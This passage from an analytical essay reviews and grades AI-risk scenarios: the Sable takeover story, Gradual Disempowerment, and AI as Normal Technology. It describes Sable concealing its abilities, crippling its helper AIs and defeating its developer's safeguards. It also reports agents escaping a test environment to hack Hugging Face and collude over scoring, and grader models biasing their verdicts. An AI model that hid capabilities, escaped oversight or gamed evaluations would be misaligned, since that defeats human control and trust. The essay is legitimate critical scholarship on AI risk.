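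| No defence works | People get only one attempt, and the present plans for safe AI won't succeed | Every safeguard at Galvanic fails, and nobody outside stops Sable in time |
| No rival AI matters | Many AIs would lead to the same result | No other AI is as capable as Sable |

The book gives most space to goals, but reviewers still found gaps. Transformer's *Book Review* accepts that a superintelligence might want something strange, but argues that the book doesn't adequately explain why this must end in extermination, since people keep monkeys around. A reader replied that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species, which supports the book's claim that indifference can be enough to wipe out humanity. The reply doesn't settle whether a few people would survive, as in Clymer's story, or none.

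Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, raises a more awkward objection to the same premise. The book says we should expect AI to have alien goals because companies train it rather than design it by hand. But in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would design AI by hand, and he expected alien goals then too. If the conclusion holds either way, it can't depend on training. Collier adds that training might even make alien goals less likely, because today's models learn from human writing and absorb human values and habits of thought.

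The second premise rests partly on Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation that Sable produces over a trillion lists of numbers in its sixteen hours. If each list were worth one word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all. But the work is spread over 200,000 processors, so each does less than a month's worth of human thinking. The total amounts to one very long train of thought only if the processors can combine their work almost perfectly, and the story assumes they can.

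Sable's victory also has to be complete. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that each step towards extinction needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't support the whole path. People live in many places and very different conditions, so a global disaster doesn't automatically kill everyone, and an author has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation all fail. According to the website's index to *Part II*, the ending is Yudkowsky and Soares' best guess at what is physically possible. That is a reason to think a superintelligence could kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to think nobody could interfere while Sable was still far from superintelligence.

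The book's website calls it hard to predict whether one AI will dominate, and the book says the story could have featured thousands of superhuman systems, all waiting for the day when a change of strategy would succeed. But those systems cooperate, or at least don't warn anyone. A rival with its own strange goals would have good reason to expose Sable if it expected to lose from Sable's victory. The premise that no rival matters therefore does more than simplify the plot, because someone who rejects it could accept everything the book says about goals and still expect a different ending.

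### Whether the story needs a sudden leap

The longest argument about the book concerns how abruptly AI improves. Collier thinks the story and the near-certainty of doom both depend on a fast takeoff, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and never defends. She argues that if progress is continuous, people can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance to get alignment right. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

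Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agrees with Yudkowsky. Harms, who also works at MIRI, points out that Sable can't improve itself much until people have lost, and says this was deliberate, to show that the case doesn't require runaway self-improvement. He argues that people get one attempt because failure is lethal and irreversible, however familiar the technology is. He compares this to having a single chance to deflect an asteroid. Earlier space missions would teach us a great deal, but a miss would still kill everyone.

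The website supports this reading of the plot. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible version. They could have had Galvanic order Sable to improve itself, which would have taken the story straight from the opening to superintelligence.

Collier later conceded that she had made the book's view sound too extreme. She now argues that it requires a radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and the systems before it. This is a better objection, because a large difference between two successive models doesn't require runaway self-improvement. Sable arrives with three new abilities, and Galvanic's safeguards fail just as Sable's thinking changes. Vaniver, commenting on *More Was Possible*, also notes that Sable goes rogue after changing itself into something unlike its predecessors. He thinks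 Collier is probably right that the book treats present safety work as irrelevant, though "insufficient" may be a clearer word. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* reports a similar impression of the whole book, that Yudkowsky and Soares adopt a broader picture of AI progress but still sound as if they believed the old one.

AI in Context's video retelling removes Sable's most unusual abilities. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much like a larger version of current models, and it still wins. That suggests the plot can work without a breakthrough. But people can read the thoughts of an AI that reasons in words, and separate copies may disagree or give one another away. The retelling therefore has to rely more heavily than the book on people failing to notice or act, because in the book they had no means of reading Sable's thoughts.

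Harms is right that continuous progress doesn't guarantee a second chance against an AI strong enough to take over. Collier is also right that the value of practice on weaker systems depends on how similar they are to the dangerous one. The story assumes that Sable is different from them, but Harms himself says the degree of similarity is hard to predict.

### A careful company and an absent government

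Galvanic is more careful than a reader might expect. It uses other AI systems to supervise Sable and sets traps to catch misbehaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that if the company had been careless, readers could have blamed the disaster on a cynical portrait of the industry. They expect the most reckless companies to be much less careful than Galvanic, and point out that three responsible developers can't prevent a catastrophe if a fourth goes ahead.

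Galvanic still behaves in character when it fails. Its training method is new, nobody knows what Sable will be able to do, and the company relies on precautions that worked on less capable models. Commercial pressure makes that a believable mistake. The governments' behavior is harder to judge because the story barely lets them act. In an aside, the company alerts officials, a president's advisers argue over whether to order a smarter AI before another country builds one, and the cautious advisers win. Then foreign spies steal a copy and less careful people run it. This is reasonable, but the story spends only one sentence undoing the best decision any government makes. *AI 2027* gives its oversight committee's vote far more space, so readers can see what each side knew and why the losing side lost.

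Sable behaves consistently. It hides abilities that would alarm people, and it avoids most of the trouble that Agent-4 has with its successor in *AI 2027*. Sable's helpers are better than it only in narrow fields, and it has damaged their general abilities so that they follow orders. Controlling them is much easier than aligning a superior mind, a task Sable postpones until people can no longer exploit a mistake.

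### The premises and the evidence

Several reviewers wanted more evidence and less storytelling. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book relies on parables and the Sable story instead of the proof its title promises. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls the argument urgent but poorly developed. Kraus (2025) states his conclusion in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

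El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, went further and compared the case made by the book and by *AI 2027* with the record of 2023 to 2025. He divided the case into three steps: AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethal goals. He found no instance of any step. He reported that people had conceived every major advance in how models work, and that attempts at self-improvement levelled off after one or two cycles. He attributed flattery and invented facts to ordinary statistical faults, not hostile intention.

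El Louadi's charts are weaker than his list. One shows smooth progress without acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a formula that assumes smooth progress, so an acceleration caused by AI couldn't have appeared in it. Another compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi also treats accelerating self-improvement as a necessary link, but the Sable story doesn't involve it until people have already lost.

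Since he wrote, METR's November 2026 estimate, discussed above in connection with *AI 2027*, has suggested that AI has begun to speed up AI research at one leading company. That is still far from an AI that redesigns itself without people.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

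The incident is most relevant to the premise that AI can plan against human restrictions. El Louadi had found no autonomous strategic awareness in existing systems, but within eight months hundreds of agents were coordinating an attack that their developer hadn't asked for. The incident also shows that one set of safeguards failed, which makes Sable's escape more believable. It is much weaker evidence about goals, because trying to learn how a test is scored is very different from trying to create a world without people. It also doesn't show that an AI could withstand a determined response or that rival systems wouldn't interfere.

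Both sides of the dispute over second chances can cite the incident. People got a warning and survived it, as Collier would expect. Harms had already answered that a failed attempt by a weaker AI may teach us something but gives nobody experience with an AI that can win. He also thinks developers have seen a steady trickle of such warnings without changing course.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want anything. When the newsletter reposted the review in 2026, it added a result from Anthropic suggesting that AIs might be starting to want things. When models grading transcripts learned that a negative judgement would bring punishment for the transcript's author, they judged about 74 per cent of the transcripts positively. When a positive judgement would bring the punishment, the figure fell to 3 per cent. The models seem to have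 put something ahead of accurate grading, which supports the claim that training produces preferences nobody asked for. But the preference looks more like sympathy than indifference, so it is poor evidence for the kind of goals that Sable has.

### What different readers can learn

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for people who haven't followed the debate about AI risk. Many of them probably expect danger to come from a hostile machine or a careless company, but in the story Sable doesn't hate anyone and Galvanic takes precautions. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the first two parts to general readers despite disagreeing with the central thesis. The story makes Part I's argument easier to picture, but it adds no reason to believe the premises, and a vivid plot can make them seem better supported than they are.

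For a reader who already accepts those premises, the story almost entirely restates the argument of Part I. Extinction would still follow from that argument without Galvanic, the mathematics problems or the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when they tell unpersuaded readers that their case doesn't depend on the details. The sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong would change the book's title only by adding "probably" before "dies".

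Even so, Harms says that one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing that the case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. An insider can thus revise a belief about how the danger arises and still expect the same outcome.

People who reject the book's certainty may still agree with its most modest proposal, to prepare now so that governments can pause AI development later. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a critic of the book, wrote in an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that having this option would be extremely valuable. The story offers little help in designing such an option, because it doesn't show when a pause would have stopped Sable or what officials would have needed to know to order one.

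### The grades

The story has one ending and no fully developed alternative, so it gets no grade for differentiation.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Partly met | Part I argues for strange goals and great power, and events in 2026 make an escape easier to believe. The complete failure of human defences and the absence of a rival AI lack comparable support. |
| Internal consistency | Met | Sable hides its abilities for good reason and avoids having to control a superior mind too early. Galvanic's mistake fits its situation. |
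| Visible driving uncertainties | Not met | Other routes change the events but never the ending. The website names the two assumptions that would change it, only to dismiss them. |
| Challenge | Partly met | General readers get reasons to doubt that a careful company is enough. Those who accept Part I learn at most that the danger doesn't require runaway self-improvement. |
| Traceability | Partly met | Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they chose the setting, the pace and the developer. Outsiders can't trace why each defence fails or how likely any step is. |

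## Gradual disempowerment without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without an AI like Sable that sets out to seize power. In this account, companies, governments and audiences replace people with AI task by task, because the AI does each task better or more cheaply. Eventually the institutions that run society no longer need people and stop responding to them. Nobody plans this, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in human extinction.

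### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also depend on people. A factory needs healthy workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a belief dies out if nobody passes it on. People can easily overlook how much this dependence protects them, because every society so far has had it.

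AI that can do people's work removes institutions' need for people and weakens people's deliberate control over institutions. A strike achieves little if machines keep the factory running, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies can ignore its citizens. Institutions also reward some activities that harm people, such as making addictive entertainment, and AI can do these more effectively than people do. Anyone who refuses to replace people with AI falls behind competitors who replace them.

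Losses in one domain make losses in the others harder to correct. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the companies succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend.

Many people might feel well off for much of this time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, a shrinking share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of the spending in an economy worth 100. If the economy grows to 1,000 and their share falls to 20 per cent, they direct 200, more than twice as much as before, while AI systems direct 800. Their disempowerment becomes absolute if those systems outbid them for land, energy and food.

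### Earlier accounts of slow failure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a similar scenario before Kulveit and colleagues did. Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can use it to reduce reported crime, but suppressing complaints also reduces reported crime. Investors might own more and more on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have influence. In his scenario, people correct such failures at first, until the system becomes too complex for them. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

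In the second half of Christiano's essay, some AI systems do seek influence, and they may take control during a crisis. He presented both halves as what would happen if developers failed to make AI do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even aligning each AI system wouldn't be enough to prevent disempowerment.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes smaller harms that build up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Her illustration is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Manipulation, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and mass surveillance also weaken society. Her story ends in collapse, whereas in *Gradual Disempowerment* the economy might run better than ever without serving people. The warning signs would therefore differ, since a record year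 for growth would count against Kasirzadeh's account but not against *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Mechanisms without a plot

Kahn and Wiener wanted a scenario to show a sequence of events and the points where someone could have changed it. *Gradual Disempowerment* has few dates, no specific actors and no turning points. It explains how one kind of future could come about and what that future would be like, so it is closer to a scenario's causal outline than to a finished scenario.

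The outline covers many possible stories because it doesn't depend on whether human-level AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, or on whether an American or a Chinese company builds it. This breadth also makes it hard to test. If people still run their governments in 2040, a defender can say that the process has barely begun, and no published date contradicts this.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns the gradual disempowerment argument into a flowchart of measurable steps, in which AI spreads, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford the basics. A government could interrupt this sequence by paying everyone an income. Because the flowchart concentrates on the economy, it leaves out the argument's explanation of why governments might not do so.

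Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly a critique, but it also contains a fuller story. About 20 leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. They adopt beliefs that excuse their behavior, such as the idea that an AI's wishes matter as much as theirs. A prudent minority invests carefully but controls less and less. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected, probably because it gives people reasons to go along with their own loss of influence.

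### Votes, property and honest advice

The hardest part to believe is that people who notice they are losing power won't use the votes, property and legal authority they still have. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of why they don't.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI, so they could ban it from critical sectors or let AI-run businesses grow only as those businesses earn trust. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people routinely delegate decisions and keep ways to take them back, so a permanent loss of control would require those ways to disappear too.

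Kulveit and colleagues expect officials to rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws. A state with automated security forces would also have less to fear from a revolt. This explains how voters could lose influence late in the process, but not why they wouldn't act earlier, while officials still understood the laws and the army consisted of people.

Davidson argues that people would still own the capital even if human wages disappeared. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn money, governments can tax it. Owners would also decide which films and ideas find a market. Since only a small fraction of people own much, Davidson expects power to become extremely concentrated, but doesn't expect everyone to be disempowered.

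Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on either need the state to keep acting in their interest. A pensioner who loses his pension can't earn more money the way a worker who loses her savings can. Kulveit also doubted that formal rights remain effective. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends it. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual change.

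Davidson's question about the people at the top is harder to answer. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, they can have truthful AI advisers that would warn them before they lost everything. Kulveit answered that presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they control them, and that an institution's AI would also serve the institution.

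Honest advice may also fail to protect the people who get it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that an AI that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. Developers who check before release that no single answer can do much harm would miss this, because the user's trust grows after release. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. Such a team may win because it is faster, even if its work reflects human values less well, and warning its slower rivals would not help them keep up.

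Leaders who believed the warning would have to make a deal. Davidson likens their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by breaking an agreement alone but both do badly if both break it. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round if both show restraint, 1 if neither does, and 5 in the round when it breaks the deal alone. After a breach, nobody shows restraint again. With q as the chance that another round follows, restraint pays if

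3 / (1 − q) ≥ 5 + q / (1 − q), which means q ≥ 0.5.

A deal fails if one breach could win the whole contest, because then there may be no next round. A slow process has many rounds, so leaders have time and a good chance to protect their own positions, even though the same slow pace makes the loss of influence hard for the public to notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains much better how most people could lose their influence than how everyone could.

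### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, leave the social mechanisms in their gradual scenarios largely unexplained. In both accounts, feedback only makes matters worse and the public hardly reacts. Historically, by contrast, people have interpreted new technology, organised and fought over it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

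Jedlička expects similar conflicts over AI. People whose income depends on AI might form a bloc to defend its spread, and those who lost work or independence might form one to oppose it. Many of the workers at risk are highly skilled and may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because AI will spread at different speeds under different institutions. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of its economy.

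The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before such AI exists. Expectations also drive bank runs, in which customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could instead help prevent disempowerment by provoking resistance.

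Jedlička's complaint about feedback is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss the forces that now protect people, and their central claim is that AI weakens them, but they leave out the struggle while those forces are still strong. Jedlička's examples also offer limited reassurance. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, they had leverage because the studios still needed writers. Resistance therefore has to come before AI can replace the people who resist, and readers can't tell from an account without dates whether it would.

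Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment and doesn't offer a systematic procedure for building the branching scenarios the critique calls for. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to supply an institutional mechanism. In its account, selective outrage makes public debate look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI. People then lose the skill to challenge its decisions, and eventually they can't take power back. But each step leads to the next without anyone pushing back, so Jedlička's objection applies here too.

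### What decides the outcome

Kulveit and colleagues say they don't know how much influence people can lose and still regain it. They also propose ways to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's, so they don't treat disempowerment as inevitable.

The argument leaves other uncertainties implicit. On the three disputes that Sarma and colleagues identified, it assumes that AI becomes better than people at almost everything, that it eventually spreads through almost every institution, and that no single system pulls far ahead first. Christiano was more explicit about the last assumption, writing that a fast enough takeoff would move his expectations closer to the usual story of sudden takeover. The argument also depends on how strong competitive pressure is and on whether an institution's AI obeys the people who head it.

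It is also unclear why the economy, the state and culture, which now support human influence in one another, would begin to undermine it. In a cross-impact example with invented scores, strong human influence in one domain adds 1 to the score for strong influence in each of the other two, and weak influence subtracts 1. When influence is strong everywhere, each domain scores +2, so the arrangement is stable and protects people as long as nothing else changes.

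Suppose AI now works against human influence in the economy with a score of −3. The economy's sum drops to −1, and human influence there becomes weak. The state receives −1 from the economy and +1 from culture, a tie, so human influence there stays strong. But if AI also works against human influence in the state, with a score of only −1, it becomes weak there too. Culture then has a sum of −2, so human influence weakens there without any direct pressure from AI. Removing AI's two scores then would not restore human influence, because each domain would still receive −2 from the other two.

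The example supports the claim that losses can spread and become hard to reverse. But with these scores, this happens only if AI exerts strong pressure in one domain and at least some in a second. Davidson disputes that AI would exert this pressure in the economy, because he expects people to keep their capital. Someone who agrees with him has little reason to expect the other losses.

### A falling share for employees

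Kulveit and colleagues mention labour's share of income as a traditional measure that researchers could watch. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees got less than half.

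This is what one would expect from the argument if employers needed people less. Fortune (2026) reports that the share fell from 58 per cent in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, an average of about 0.15 percentage points a year. Over the next twelve months it fell by 1.8 points, about twelve times as fast. Economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) attribute part of the recent decline to AI, because companies are spending on data centres and delaying or reducing hiring.

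But one year is a short period for such a comparison, and the decline began long before companies could replace many people with AI. The Federal Reserve's Barr, using a different measure, dates its start to 2001 in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online cites weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) reports one economist's view that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. The level is not new either, as official data in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* put it at 49.5 per cent in 1929.

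Some of the change also comes from accounting. The official figures count as income the rent that homeowners would earn if they let their homes. According to ITIF, an American think tank, rental income rose by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent. Scarcer housing can reduce employees' share of income even if no one loses influence to AI.

A more basic limit is that the measure separates employees' income from all other income, most of which also belongs to people. A fall in the share to 20 per cent would be as consistent with Davidson's concentration of wealth as with the disempowerment of everyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that could distinguish the two, such as how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Another informative test would be whether a government that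 tried to raise the employees' share succeeded.

### Readers who trust alignment

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives reason to ask whose goals an aligned AI would pursue. Many people who work on AI safety expect the future to go well if developers solve alignment. But a company could use an AI to keep customers watching for ten hours a day, and the AI would still count as aligned because it does exactly what the company wants.

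Davidson thinks alignment would solve most of the problem. Millions of AI systems could work on the remaining faults at more than 100 times human speed, so a world of slightly misaligned AI might not last long enough for people to lose control. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

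Much of this dispute depends on what "alignment" means. Kulveit accepts that AI which carried out humanity's considered wishes would prevent gradual disempowerment. His argument is about AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson replied that if AI were aligned to that degree, gradual disempowerment would worry him much less than power-seeking AI. But the extreme concentration of power he expects would also be bad for most people, and this narrower kind of alignment wouldn't prevent it.

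Davidson does accept the point about culture. In the past, a way of life that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to disappear. Once AI does the work, such a culture could survive and spread, even if each AI obeyed its developer.

### The grades

These grades apply to the argument as an outline. It includes few events, which leaves less room for contradictions than in *AI 2027*. It gets no grade for differentiation because it describes only one general path.

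| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Partly met | Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why institutions would replace people and most people could lose influence. They give much weaker ones why leaders and owners would lose it too. |
| Internal consistency | Met | The steps fit together if AI serves institutions more than the people who head them. |
| Visible driving uncertainties | Partly met | The authors admit that they don't know when the loss becomes irreversible, and they propose countermeasures. They don't follow a future in which resistance succeeds or countries diverge. |
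| Challenge | Met | Readers who think alignment is enough get good reason to ask whom an aligned AI would serve. |
| Traceability | Met | The authors set out their claims and the links between them clearly enough for Davidson and Jedlička to dispute particular steps. |

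## AI as Normal Technology as a rival account

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations stay in charge. They don't expect AI to become more capable than the people who try to control it, as it does in *AI 2027*, the Sable story and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

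"AI as Normal Technology" describes today's AI, predicts how it will develop in the foreseeable future and recommends how to treat it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome. They attach no probabilities to it, and they argue that such numbers have no sound basis in debates about AI risk.

### Why better models change the economy slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic effects into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, people start using the products, and eventually organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give the example of a language model that becomes a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps.

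Each stage has its own obstacles. A model that passes the bar exam can't be trusted with a legal filing, because exams test the knowledge that models are best at. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put the cars in harder traffic only after they had proved safe in easier traffic. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection.

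People also need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electrification was slow to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and jobs around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry little about the speed of research because the stages that follow it take much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a new method takes 2 years to develop, a product 3, early adoption 5 and the reorganisation of an industry 15, for a total of 25 years. If AI made the research instantaneous, the total would still be 23 years.

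### From slow adoption to resilience

Slow adoption gives people time to test AI before they depend on it. A system has to work in minor tasks before anyone lets it make important decisions, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect one that takes commands too literally to fail early. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would switch it off. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, as Agent-4 tries to do in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

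This testing supports the claim in "AI as Normal Technology" that ordinary means of control will be enough. Companies can audit AI systems, monitor them, limit their access and install switches that stop them when something goes wrong. People who use AI will also keep up with it in most tasks, so more and more jobs will consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results. Companies have a commercial reason to keep people in these jobs, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Waymo, for example, was cautious with its self-driving cars and outlasted less careful rivals. The essay gives social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators acted slowly.

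If control happens mostly where people use AI, defences belong there too. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can check for signs of fraud whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, because such limits concentrate power and can fail after a single leak.

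The argument is weakest where it infers safety from slow adoption. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. They were answering Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify restrictions on what companies release. They replied that restrictions would work for a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, by contrast, would help against any attacker.

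The reply is convincing about the limits of restrictions, but it doesn't show that governments will build resilience instead. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has invested too little in resilience and is bad at the patient work across many agencies that it requires. Their plan shares a weakness with Plan A in *AI 2040*, since both need the American government to perform much better than it usually does.

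### A future or a denial of other futures

The essay describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than today and much of human work is supervision. But it has no events, dates or named actors, so it is even further from a finished scenario than *Gradual Disempowerment*. When the *AI 2027* authors asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025, but they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that people's choices could lead to radically different futures, and that detailed forecasts make sense only to those who expect superintelligence.

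That is a fair reason not to give a date for each event, but an exploratory scenario could show several of those choices and where they lead. A hospital manager or a minister learns from the essay that change will be slow, but not what a slow transition looks like halfway through.

The guide also calls the thesis "almost tautological" for readers who share its picture of cause and effect. If the main limits on AI lie outside the technology, and better technology can't remove them, then AI's effects must be gradual, which nearly restates the premise. The charge doesn't fully apply to the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor support the premise with history and make two predictions that could turn out false. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

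*AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission for a rival to *AI 2027*, in which robot armies decide the outcome.

### Whether the limits hold inside AI companies

The *AI 2027* team at the AI Futures Project published its main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in 2025. In it, the team argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption even if hospitals are cautious, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The two sources' figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things, and neither shows how often AI changed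 a treatment.

The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI's slow progress at driving may only show that it needs too much data. An AI that learned from fewer examples would shorten product development, though regulators would still want proof that it was safe.

The team's more important objection concerns AI companies, which are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and free to try each new model immediately. If such a company in the invented example needed only half a year for everything after the research, instant research would shorten its whole cycle from two and a half years to half a year. AI development could then be five times as fast, even if the same advance hardly mattered to a factory.

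Events in 2026 support this objection as far as adoption is concerned. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by May, Claude had written 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the AI also sped up the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still describes recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor, as something the company hasn't reached.

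Narayanan replied in a 2026 note that handing tasks to AI falls far short of automating the whole process. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, deliver only moderately faster and haven't clearly improved their products. He expects the same pattern in AI research, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, which could reduce what the field discovers even if each researcher produces more.

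In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about research directly. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and answered criticism mainly by adding caveats. A different model made nearly all the same mistakes when it repeated one of the projects.

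This is good evidence that an AI can have engineering skill without research judgement, but two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who took part in the study, also have a stake in the result. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. Narayanan thinks AI could overcome these weaknesses soon, and he bases his case on the other bottlenecks.

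Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that AI is abruptly changing research jobs and expects rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff. In his view, a laboratory could work faster than it used to without producing a superintelligence within months.

If research accelerates sharply, Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI. The argument holds up well for economic benefits, because a hospital would still have to change how it works to use a discovery made at Anthropic. It is weaker for risks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test, and they could do damage without any customer adopting them.

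### What both camps accept

In November 2025 the two teams published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk magazine's newsletter. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together. Before the statement, participants in a two-day workshop had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

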